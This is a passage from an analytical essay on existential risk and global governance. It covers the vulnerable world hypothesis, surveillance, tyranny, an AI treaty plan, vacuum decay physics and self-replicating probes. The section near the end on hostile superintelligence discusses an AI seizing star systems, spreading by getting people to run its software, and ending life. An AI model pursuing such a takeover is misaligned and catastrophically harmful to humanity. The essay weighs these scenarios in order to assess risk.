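Each state could in principle watch its own laboratories and citizens without help from abroad. But if one release of a germ could kill billions, a state that declined to do so would endanger all the others. Bostrom imagines an otherwise well-governed state that refuses because its constitution protects privacy, and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. If each of 195 states had an independent 99 per cent chance of policing well enough, the chance that all of them did would be only 14 per cent. For any one country, a danger that cannot leave the Solar System is still a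 spreading risk, because it can cross every border on Earth.

The other states would therefore need some way to make the reluctant one comply. Bostrom says this power need only cover the highest-stakes problems, and that strong multilateral institutions might hold it. A single superpower that could impose a solution in an emergency might also hold it. An authority that could force every state to monitor its own citizens would be close to a singleton, even if it left taxes and schools alone. But the hypothesis does not show that every danger requires a singleton. A treaty might be enough if cheating were easy to detect and no state could gain by leaving.

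Waiting for a clear warning is risky, because agreements between states take years to negotiate and the warning might come only hours or days before the harm. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades, yet achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that building it would create some of the same dangers as using it.

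### Objections to the hypothesis and its remedies

The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that people might ever develop. Even an invention that destroyed civilisation would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilisation-destroying capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Many positions lie between the two. An invention's danger also depends on its surroundings, because a germ that could kill millions in one population might do little harm in another with different immunity.

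A vulnerable world is still plausible despite this. Nielsen sketches a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would probably never have seen fire, since carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns hot enough to split carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so anyone who learned enough chemistry could set the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example still answers the common reassurance that a simple recipe for catastrophe would already have happened by accident, because people who understand a subject can find things that chance would almost never produce.

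Nielsen thinks humanity should be extremely hesitant to accept ubiquitous surveillance, and suspects there are other solutions. But he also asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with the information they hold. This is weak evidence about a worldwide system, because a global authority might remove most of the checks that exist now. Apple has competitors and no power of life and death over its customers, and people can appeal to courts or move to another country.

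Cremer and Kemp object more strongly to the remedies. Attempts to reduce a risk can create new risks, and governments have often used emergencies to increase their power. The Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without prosecution. The threat of nuclear war led to unprecedented secrecy and to the president alone having the power to launch the country's nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster.

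They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also say that the people who run it often belong to the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that create the dangers. This is a serious problem for the Panopticon, because watching every private citizen does nothing about a weapons programme run by the watchers. The evidence on terrorism is less decisive, because today's surveillance is much less thorough than Bostrom's imaginary system. Its failures do not show that his system would fail, though nobody has evidence that his would work either.

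Cremer and Kemp prefer bans and moratoriums on dangerous technologies, approved by assemblies of ordinary citizens. Their example is a 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed further research. It shows that states can sometimes give up a weapon without a world government. But a ban on a more tempting technology would also have to restrain states that refused to sign, and no ban could remove the glass and metal needed to make "easy nukes". They also call surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his position. Bostrom says that his argument counts in favour of both preventive policing and global governance, but he does not judge whether they would be desirable overall.

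### Caplan's totalitarian threat

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world government could be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. He starts from the fact that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, with no serious threat from within. Their systems were most secure while they were starving millions. Succession weakened those systems because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

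Caplan thinks those successors lost faith mainly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime could cut off contact to keep its future leaders loyal, but then it would stop learning from other countries, fall behind and eventually become easy to overthrow. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its leaders would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

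Technology could also solve the problem of succession. Caplan mentions brain scans that expose secret sceptics, genetic tests that keep independent thinkers out of the ruling party, psychiatric drugs that make people docile, and life extension that lets a dictator rule indefinitely. He thinks better surveillance would matter much less, since these regimes could already control ordinary dissenters. He may underestimate surveillance, because a freedom tag would also record what party officials said in private and so could help expose the secret sceptics among them.

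He estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5 per cent |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1 per cent |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25 per cent |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3 per cent |
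| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10 per cent |

Caplan admits that these numbers are guesses, but they show how much he thinks depends on having more than one country. By his estimates, lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely if the world unifies as it is if the number of countries never falls. The estimates also imply that the chance of unification is at most 20 per cent, since a higher chance would push the overall risk above 5 per cent.

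Caplan accepts that a small chance of tyranny would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. If lasting tyranny is exactly as bad as the catastrophes it would replace, his figures imply that a world government would have to cut the risk of those catastrophes by about 25 percentage points over the same period to be worthwhile. In a 2008 Econlib post, he says nuclear war is the only threat in the book that gives him pause. Someone who expected many black balls could accept all his estimates about tyranny and still favor world government.

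The chapter reports correspondence in which Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become later. Bostrom also suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent anyone from monopolizing such a breakthrough long enough to do that.

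In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom takes the danger seriously but says little about how great it is. He says a world government could be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, since the rulers might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. He suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it, and so that officials see only the information they need, but he does not say how likely this is to work.

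He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse project begun in a panic. Even if surveillance did increase that risk overall, he thinks the increase might be worth accepting for protection from easy mass destruction. Caplan's argument suggests that the added risk is serious, because under a worldwide tyranny no free country would be left to show people what they had lost. Settlements around other stars might one day provide that comparison, but for now everyone lives on the same planet.

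### A proposed agreement on AI

*AI 2040: Plan A* is meant to provide strong international control of AI without a world government. It is a detailed scenario of what forecasters at the AI Futures Project think should happen, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It was released in July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

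Under the plan, countries declare the chips and data centres they use for AI and temporarily stop training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency". hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary* that this would require leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, the deal would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part in making chips. Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. About 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare.

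The main penalty is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which each power could destroy the other's AI computing capacity but would lose its own. Some American data centres would be in Mongolia and some Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could reach them more easily. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that exposed data centres could tempt a rival to seize or sabotage them, or to strike during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, but these data centres could not survive one.

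The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. It also warns that the plan would enable surveillance by giving governments physical access to almost everything people ask AI systems to do. Companies could promise to keep no records, but that promise could cover only a small part of this work. The limit for work under the promise is the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, one millionth of the 100 billion for work without it. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan could work with much more privacy, and that most alternatives would make surveillance worse.

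Plan A is a treaty between two rivals, the United States and China, with inspections and a heavy penalty for breaking it. It is not a singleton, because it creates no agency above them. Both would keep their own armies, taxes and regulators, and either could leave and survive the loss of its chips. Smaller countries would have less choice. In the scenario, a training method is banned everywhere if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe, so on this one subject a small state would face something close to a higher authority.

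The two strongest states would face none, and the critic complains that the plan gives them no procedure for settling disagreements. A co-author of the plan replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited better ideas. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a worrying breakthrough in 2031. The American president phones Xi Jinping, and they threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

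## Vacuum decay and other dangers that no neighbour could stop

Once people live around many stars, a badly run star system endangers only itself, unless its disasters can spread to others. Vacuum decay started by one laboratory would spread and destroy every other system in the galaxy, however well those systems policed themselves. Neither shields nor spare settlements would help.

Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* contrasts vacuum decay with asteroids, supernovae and blasts from black holes. Those leave rocks, gas and dust, which might one day form new planets and perhaps new life. Vacuum decay would change the laws of physics so that matter as we know it could not exist, leaving nothing to resettle.

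### How a bubble forms

Fields fill all of space, and physicists call a state a vacuum if no small change would lower the fields' energy. One of these is the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. Its value is like the position of a ball in a hilly landscape, where height stands for energy. In a vacuum, the ball rests at the bottom of a valley and rolls back after a small push. If there is a deeper valley beyond the hill, the vacuum is "false", or metastable. Quantum mechanics then gives the ball a tiny chance of tunnelling, which means passing through the hill without the energy to climb over it.

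The change would start in one tiny bubble. The 2026 essay *Destroying the universe* compares this to opening a fizzy drink. The dissolved gas would have less energy as bubbles, but making a bubble's surface takes energy. Small bubbles have a lot of surface for their volume, so they dissolve again. Only a bubble that happens to get past a critical size keeps growing.

Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, gives the mathematics for a bubble with a thin wall. At radius R its energy is

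E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV,

where σ is the energy of each unit of wall area and ΔV is the energy that each unit of volume gives up. The cost grows with the square of the radius and the gain with its cube. The total peaks at R = 2σ/ΔV, the critical radius. If σ and ΔV are both 1, the numbers are:

| Radius | Cost of the wall | Gain from the interior | Total energy | What the bubble does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
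| 1 | 12.6 | 4.2 | 8.4 | Shrinks |
| 2 | 50.3 | 33.5 | 16.8 | Balances, just |
| 3 | 113.1 | 113.1 | 0 | Grows |
| 4 | 201.1 | 268.1 | −67.0 | Grows |

A bubble that appears spontaneously has no outside source of energy, so it must tunnel straight to radius 3, where its total energy is zero. Anyone trying to trigger decay would have to supply the 16.8 units of energy at the peak. The thin-wall formula is only a rough guide to the Higgs field, whose second valley may be far deeper than the first, but bubbles there also have a critical size.

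In 1980 Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia worked out how gravity would affect such a bubble. According to a passage quoted in *Destroying the universe*, they had hoped that some unfamiliar kind of life might eventually arise inside, but found that the interior would collapse. Strumia notes that a black hole can form within the bubble while the wall keeps expanding, so the collapse would not save anyone outside.

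Energy released inside the bubble drives its wall to almost the speed of light. Even at 99.9999 per cent of light speed, a wall from Proxima Centauri would give only about two minutes of warning, and a real one would be faster. A longer warning would not help, because no known shield would work and only people already fleeing at nearly the speed of light could stay ahead. Any useful warning would have to come from detecting the preparations, before the bubble existed.

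How much vacuum decay matters depends on whether a lower-energy state exists, whether anyone could push the field into it, and how much energy that would take.

### Whether a lower-energy state exists

The evidence comes from the Standard Model, the theory that describes all the known particles and every force except gravity. In this theory, the shape of the energy landscape at very high values of the Higgs field depends mainly on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, the heaviest known particle. A heavier top quark makes the vacuum less stable. With the measured masses, the energy falls below that of our own vacuum once the field reaches roughly 10¹⁰ GeV, about 40 million times its present value. (Physicists use the gigaelectronvolt, or GeV, for energies, masses and field strengths alike. A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV.)

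Measurements of the top quark's mass lie close to the boundary between a stable and a metastable vacuum. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, report that a completely stable vacuum requires a top quark lighter than 171.53 GeV, give or take 0.42. The Particle Data Group's average and a measurement from the CMS experiment both lie within about one standard deviation of that limit, too close to show whether the vacuum is completely stable. Another determination lies 2.6 standard deviations above it, which would favour metastability. Experiments usually measure the mass as a setting in their simulations, and converting this into the mass that the theory needs adds uncertainty. Baer and Barger expect that a future electron–positron collider could measure the mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV.

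Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether the vacuum is stable, because the calculation assumes that the Standard Model holds at energies far beyond any experiment. Undiscovered particles could make the vacuum stable or even less stable. *A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025) discusses a theory whose extra particles seem at first to give the vacuum a lifetime shorter than the present age of the universe, so something else in the theory has to compensate.

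*Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) estimates the vacuum's lifetime at 10¹⁶¹ years, with 95 per cent confidence that it exceeds 10⁶⁵ years. The paper defines the lifetime as the time by which a bubble has probably formed in an observer's past light cone, the region from which light could have reached them. The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old.

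The newest calculation gives a rate of decay instead of a number of years. Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, found that earlier work had overcounted some field fluctuations, which made its calculated rate a million times too low. The corrected rate is 10⁻⁸⁷¹ bubbles per billion years in each cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light-years on a side. The observable universe contains roughly 12,000 such cubes, so the chance of a bubble forming anywhere in it over the next billion years is about one in 10⁸⁶⁷.

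A correction by a factor of a million hardly matters here, because uncertainty in the inputs changes the decay rate far more. Baratella and colleagues used a top quark mass of 172.57 GeV, with an error of 0.29 GeV. If the true mass is 0.29 GeV higher, decay is 10¹⁷⁵ times as fast. Natural decay is negligible even at that rate, unless new physics changes these figures drastically.

### What it would take to trigger it

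Strumia calculates that the smallest disturbance of the Higgs field sufficient to trigger vacuum decay holds about 500 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram person by a metre. But all of that energy has to go into a region about 10⁻²⁵ metres across, billions of times smaller than a proton, in the form of about a thousand Higgs bosons overlapping in a coordinated wave.

This is why colliding two particles would not trigger vacuum decay at any energy. The collision would have to turn two particles into a thousand that all move in step, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number required. For a thousand bosons, Strumia finds a suppression of roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10⁴³⁴. He also reviews calculations which found that collisions producing very many Higgs bosons stay rare at high energies, contrary to some physicists' earlier suspicion that they might become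 common. A hot fireball of many particles would not work either, because heat raises the energy barrier between the two vacuum states, so decay remains exponentially slow at every temperature.

A machine that built the wave directly would avoid both problems. In Strumia's simulations, a spherical wave of about a thousand Higgs bosons converging on a point starts an expanding bubble, while a slightly weaker wave dissolves. He imagines making the wave with at least a thousand pairs of muon beams, each pair producing Higgs bosons that fly towards the centre, but a boson with the required energy would decay before travelling half a thousandth of a millimetre. *Destroying the universe* adds that ordinary collisions make bosons in particular places, whereas the wave needs each boson spread over a whole shell. Adding more collisions to compensate would fill the centre with debris and probably ruin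 the wave.

Strumia also simulated four or more beams of electrons, all spinning in the same sense relative to their motion, aimed at one point. Their combined field would make Higgs bosons accumulate there, somewhat as light builds up in a laser. A beam strength of 90 on his scale had no lasting effect, but 100 started a bubble. The total energy was about 300,000 times the minimum, but still only about as much as a small electric car's battery holds. He chose favourable settings, left out several effects, and says a full computation is needed to establish whether this could work at all.

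Each of those electrons would need about seven million times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful accelerator yet built. *Destroying the universe* estimates that the muon beams would need an accelerator 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. At the same rate of acceleration, the electrons would need one about three times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That would fit inside a single star system, so if the scheme worked, one system could do it without help from the others.

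Some physicists think tiny black holes would also set off vacuum decay around them. Strumia disagrees, and *Destroying the universe* gives the idea only a 20 per cent chance of being right. With existing methods, creating such a hole by colliding two particles would require an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. A single star system could not build that, and the builders' neighbours would have plenty of time to notice.

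The essay combines these guesses, starting with a 70 per cent chance that the Higgs vacuum is metastable. If it is, the essay gives an advanced civilisation a 10 per cent chance of being able to make the wave, and a 6 per cent chance of succeeding with black holes (20 per cent that they work, times 30 per cent that anyone could make them). Together, these give about a 10 per cent chance that people could trigger decay of the Higgs vacuum. The essay adds a 16 per cent chance that a deeper theory of gravity allows another kind of decay that people could trigger, for a total of about 25 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is almost pure guesswork, as the essay more or less admits, and the estimate for the Higgs field does not consider the electron beams.

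### The evidence from cosmic rays

The best-known reassurance is an argument Piet Hut and Martin Rees made in 1983. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years, sometimes with far more energy than particles in any accelerator. If such collisions could start vacuum decay, they should have done so already. Strumia cites an estimate of about 10¹¹ GeV for the most energetic collision so far, millions of times the energy of one at the LHC, and says that safety reports for particle colliders have relied on this estimate.

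Cosmic-ray collisions near Earth are weaker but still useful as evidence. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Even so, *Destroying the universe* calculates that the most energetic ray ever detected could produce a collision about 50 times as energetic as the LHC's. Earth has survived many such collisions, so the next few generations of colliders should be safe too.

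Strumia thinks the number of violent collisions has been greatly underestimated. Cosmic rays probably come from compact places, such as the regions around strongly magnetic neutron stars, and crowding there could make collisions up to 10⁶⁰ times as common as usually estimated. He still finds fewer than about 10⁶⁹ collisions near the dangerous energy. Each would have had a one in 10⁴³⁴ chance of starting vacuum decay, so the chance that any of them would have done so is essentially zero.

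This is reassuring about colliders but is very little evidence that advanced technology would be safe. Two-particle collisions would have been harmless even in a metastable universe, so their harmlessness is no evidence that the universe is stable. A collision of about a thousand particles might trigger vacuum decay, and Strumia finds that cosmic rays have never produced one at the relevant energy. The argument from the hot early universe has a similar weakness, because heat does not trigger this kind of decay efficiently.

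The evidence is also subject to a selection effect. Nobody can observe a place that vacuum decay has already reached, so people would find themselves in an intact region even if bubbles were fairly common elsewhere.

### What the experts think, and what "possible" means

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists the first two questions and received 20 replies, 17 of them from physicists who had published on vacuum decay. The respondents estimated the chance that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, the chance that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably induce decay, on purpose or by accident.

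| Question | Average | How the answers fell |
|---|---|---|
| Is the vacuum metastable? | 45.6 per cent | Seven said 0 to 10 per cent, six said 50, and seven said 70 to 95 |
| If so, could technology induce decay? | 18.8 per cent | Eleven said 0 per cent and five said 90 to 100 |

On the first question, most respondents agreed that the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum, but disagreed about whether to trust the model at such high energies. Several who chose 50 per cent explained that they meant "unknowable" rather than an even chance.

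The average for the second question must be too low. The paper describes five answers of at least 90 per cent, one of 50 and one of 10, which alone would bring the average of the 20 replies to at least 25 per cent. Hardly anyone gave an answer near the average. Four of those who said zero argued that decay would already have happened if anything could induce it. The five who answered at least 90 per cent argued that a sufficiently advanced and determined civilisation could do anything that the laws of physics allow.

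The twenty respondents chose to reply, so they are not a representative sample, and Stone and colleagues do not present them as one. Some physicists declined because they feared that journalists would turn the results into a scare about existing colliders. The same fear may have led some who did reply to give lower numbers.

In the essay on interstellar travel, Stone lists vacuum decay as 50 per cent likely to be real and certain to end a galactic civilisation if it starts. A commenter named Lukas objected that the experts surveyed put the chance that decay is possible in principle at about 50 per cent, but thought it much less likely that anyone could induce it. Stone answered that the 50 per cent was a personal estimate, based partly on the argument that arbitrarily advanced technology can do whatever physics permits.

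Lukas replied with the counterexample of a black hole with a mass of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physics can describe it, but nobody could ever build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Lukas is right that the laws of physics may allow a state without providing any way to reach it from here, and the thousand-boson wave could be such a state. Multiplying the survey's averages for the two questions gives a roughly 9 to 12 per cent chance that decay is both possible and inducible, depending on which average one uses for the second question. That is still a high chance for something that could destroy everyone.

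### Strange matter and more speculative dangers

Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter that might be more stable than ordinary matter and convert it on contact, as in Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario. Stone explains that extreme pressure might create it, for example when two neutron stars collide, and that the collision could throw out droplets called strangelets. A strangelet that hit Earth might convert the whole planet and scatter more droplets. Stone gives strange matter a 20 per cent chance of being real and, if it is, an 80 per cent chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation.

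The second figure looks too high. Strange matter grows by converting ordinary matter, and there is almost none between the stars, so it could spread only if droplets crossed the gap and hit something. It would spread far more slowly than a bubble travelling at nearly the speed of light, and people could see it happening and move away. Stone also suggests that an advanced civilisation might repel the droplets with gravitational waves. Neutron stars have been colliding for billions of years, and the galaxy is still full of ordinary stars and planets, which suggests that natural strangelets either do not form or do not spread well.

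Collider safety reviews have also considered strangelets, for which the cosmic-ray evidence is stronger than for vacuum decay. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon's bare surface throughout its history without turning it into strange matter. People on Earth could have noticed such a conversion, so the selection problem is much smaller.

Faster-than-light travel would undermine most of the reasoning about distances between stars, because a weapon could arrive before any news of its launch. It would also let police and messages travel faster, so it is unclear whether local containment would become harder or easier. Relativity closely links faster-than-light travel to travel into the past. Stone gives time travel a 10 per cent chance of being real, and notes that nobody can settle the question without a theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics.

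Stone also gives a 10 per cent chance to large-scale changes in physical constants, such as the strength of gravity. These numbers carry little information, because Stone gives the same 10 per cent to unrelated ideas in speculative physics, such as the decay of subatomic particles and interactions with other universes. Physicists can at least use measured masses to calculate how large a vacuum-decay bubble must be and how much energy it needs. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a machine that changes the constants, unless it works by triggering vacuum decay.

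### What a singleton could prevent

A singleton could stop people from building a dangerous machine but, as Technically Exists points out, it could not stop a bubble that formed by chance. This gap is unimportant on current estimates, because the natural rate is so low that if vacuum decay ever destroyed a civilisation, somebody would almost certainly have caused it.

Whoever starts vacuum decay might be outside the singleton's domain. Stone points out that aliens could start it and nobody here would see it coming. A singleton governing every human settlement would reduce only the human share of the risk. It might also cause the disaster itself if its scientists misjudged an experiment and no rival existed to object.

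For human settlements, though, the argument for local containment fails if a single star system can trigger vacuum decay. Good policing at home can't protect a system from a careless neighbour, and every additional system with the necessary machines adds to the danger. If triggering decay takes the resources of a whole galaxy, the other systems could prevent it by refusing to take part. If nobody can trigger it, no authority is needed to prevent it. *Destroying the universe* argues that if people could trigger decay, a completely hands-off approach to settling space would be unwise, which is a weaker claim than saying a singleton would be necessary.

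### How the expansion of the universe limits a bubble

Even a bubble that grows at the speed of light can't reach everywhere. The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so there is a distance beyond which light sent today will never arrive. As galaxies drift apart, more of them cross that limit.

A simple approximation shows how long this takes. If the expansion settles into a steady exponential with a characteristic time T, a galaxy now at distance d passes out of reach after

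t = T × ln(cT/d),

where c is the speed of light. T is about 17 billion years, so cT is about 17 billion light-years.

| Distance today | Out of reach after about |
|---|---|
| 10 billion light-years | 9 billion years |
| 1 billion light-years | 48 billion years |
| 100 million light-years | 87 billion years |
| 10 million light-years | 126 billion years |

The distance in the last row is roughly that to the nearest large galaxies outside the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller companions). The row is consistent with a commenter's claim on Stone's essay that the Local Group will be cut off from everything else in 100 to 150 billion years. After that, a bubble that starts in another group of galaxies can never reach ours.

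The same commenter suggested that fast probes could move beyond each other's reach much sooner, because two probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed. Another reader pointed out that speeds do not simply add up in relativity. Two probes travelling in opposite directions at 70 per cent of the speed of light move at about 94 per cent of it relative to each other. Without the expansion of space, a signal or a bubble could still get from one to the other. Survivors would have to keep moving in a thin shell just ahead of the destruction.

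*Destroying the universe* models this for a civilisation that spreads outward at the speed of light, in which some galaxies trigger decay as soon as people settle them. A galaxy founded late is close to the limit of what light can ever reach, so a bubble from there has little left to destroy. A bubble from behind the frontier never catches up with it. If λ is the expected number of triggers within the limit, a galaxy at a fraction y of the maximum distance survives with probability e^(−λ(1 − y²)/8). Averaged over all the galaxies, the results are:

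| Expected triggers | Share of settled galaxies that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 10 | 64 per cent |
| 100 | 12 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1.2 per cent |

About 16 triggers would destroy half the galaxies. On these generous assumptions, a few triggers would be appalling but might not be existential, since most of the civilisation's potential would survive.

This result depends on fast ships. If a galaxy needs 100 million years after settlement before anyone there can trigger decay, settlers would have to average more than 99.4 per cent of the speed of light for the frontier to stay ahead of the bubbles. If they are slower, bubbles can reach even the outermost settlements, and the share that survives falls exponentially as the number of triggers grows.

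None of this protects star systems in the same galaxy from each other. Gravity holds the Milky Way together against the expansion, so a bubble that started at one edge would reach the other in about 100,000 years. Andromeda belongs to the same gravitationally bound group, and the bubble would reach it within a few million years.

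## Machines, superintelligence and weapons that cross between stars

Nobody could stop a vacuum bubble, so its reach depends only on physics. The reach of machines, hostile AI and weapons also depends on the defences they meet. A probe that would ruin an unguarded star system might achieve nothing in a guarded one, so whether the same probe is a spreading risk or only a nuisance could change from one century to another.

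Epidemiologists have a simple way to think about this. Suppose each ruined system sends out k attacks and a fraction s of them succeed, so each loss causes k × s more. If that number is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − ks) losses, including the first. If it is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of targets. Take 1,000 attacks from each ruined system:

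| Share of attacks that defenders stop | Further losses per ruined system | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 10 | Could reach 100 billion systems in 11 steps |
| 99.9 per cent | 1 | On the borderline |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.1 | About 1.1 systems lost in total |

Civilisation can therefore survive with defences that sometimes fail. But an attacker who sends ten times as many probes cancels out a tenfold improvement in defence.

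### Self-replicating probes

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. If every probe made two working copies, the 37th generation would outnumber the 100 billion or so stars in the Milky Way. At a tenth of the speed of light, probes could cover the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The astrophysicist Michael Hart put the upper limit at two million years, including a pause at each star.

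In 2015 the novelist Charles Stross described how a single civilisation could use such probes to sterilise a galaxy. Cooper's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* breaks the scheme into four steps. Somebody builds a probe that can refuel, repair and copy itself. At each suitable star, the probe takes the planets apart and turns them into a "Matrioshka brain", a swarm of solar-powered computers that catches all the star's light. The brain then searches nearby planets for signs of life, such as oxygen or radio signals. If it finds any, it fires a "Nicoll-Dyson beam", an array of lasers powered by the star's entire output. According to Cooper, such a beam could reach targets hundreds of light-years away and would need under an hour to destroy a planet as big as Earth.

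Blowing Earth apart would take the Sun's full output for about a week, but boiling the oceans would take only about ten seconds. About 400,000 stars lie within 300 light-years of the Sun. A single armed star could boil the oceans of one Earth-like planet around each of them in less than two months of firing. More armed stars would be needed only to reach the rest of the galaxy.

Stone is certain that self-replicating machines are possible and gives them a 75 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilisation once somebody releases them. Stone cannot imagine any defence against a probe that carries interstellar lasers, studies its target's defences and redesigns itself to beat them, but admits that this is a minority view. Lukas replies that Stross's probes kill civilisations that do not yet have advanced technology. A civilisation that had it could probably watch for the machines and destroy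 their weapons before they became powerful enough to threaten it.

Lukas has the better argument about machines that try to replicate inside a settled star system. A newly landed probe has only what it carried, while the defenders can use the whole system's industry. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias adds that the heat from a replicating probe makes it easier to find, and that defenders can usually rebuild faster than the machines can bring in reinforcements.

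Empty systems are a bigger problem, because machines could copy themselves around an unguarded star 50 light-years away and build the laser there without ever entering a guarded system. The attack would succeed as long as the target was at its predicted position. People with good telescopes would see the star dim as the swarm enclosed it, but any beam they fired back would arrive 100 years after the work began, far too late to stop machines that needed only 20 years to finish. Guarding a star system against these probes therefore means watching, and perhaps policing, a large region around it.

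Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* recounts Carl Sagan and William Newman's argument that self-reproducing probes are too much like viruses to be built, because they would endanger their makers along with everyone else. That danger might deter sensible builders, but one reckless builder would be enough for Stross's scenario. Stone also quotes a warning that badly programmed probes might mutate into something malevolent. In *The end of the worlds*, Sandberg thinks accidental replicators would be unlikely to cross space unless they arose among machinery that already did. Probes sent to prepare other stars for settlement would be that kind of machinery.

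Robin Hanson, the economist who writes Overcoming Bias, doubts that Stross's galaxy would stay empty. He argues that probes standing guard would sometimes try switching to rapid growth in regions they seemed to control, and once one group succeeded, the others would have little chance of stopping it. The probes would still have killed people, but the galaxy would end up full of machines instead of lifeless.

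### Hostile superintelligence

A hostile superintelligence could use these probes or any other weapon. Stone gives it an 80 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilisation. He thinks it would probably remain a danger even if a friendly superintelligence already existed, because destruction has always been easier than protection. Countries took thousands of years to create, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone worries most about an AI with no interest in its own survival, such as one built to end suffering by ending life.

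Lukas's best guess is that advanced technology favours the defender. Nuclear weapons are weak evidence against this, because missiles on Earth reach their targets in about half an hour, leaving defenders little time to prepare. Across light-years, defenders may have much longer, and attackers have to work with old information.

An AI that had taken over one star system could take over the next only if somebody there ran software it sent, its machines landed and built without being stopped, or its weapons hit their targets. Each of these is much easier against people who have no comparable AI. A reader of Stone's essay argues that an interstellar civilisation would almost certainly have one already. On this view, the AI would control every settled system, outsiders would have no meaningful technological lead, and the AI could use distributed backups to restore most of what an attack destroyed.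 Stone replies that the first starships might leave before superintelligence exists, and that the settlers might later refuse to let an AI govern them.

The reader's reassurance does not support doing without a singleton, because a superintelligence that controls every settled system is a singleton. Separate guardian AIs in each system would not be one, but an attacker's head start in weapons could then be decisive. If a hostile AI at Proxima Centauri invented a better weapon and sent it to Earth at half the speed of light, the defenders would have only about four years' warning in which to catch up.

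Astronomers have seen no machines spreading from other stars. Sandberg points out that if AIs often destroyed their makers and then expanded, we would still have to explain why we don't see the AIs. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") also rejects hostile AI as the usual reason why civilisations fail to spread. But the absence of visible machines is weak evidence about what an AI from Earth could do, because it may only mean that nobody else has built one.

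### Harmful ideas and software

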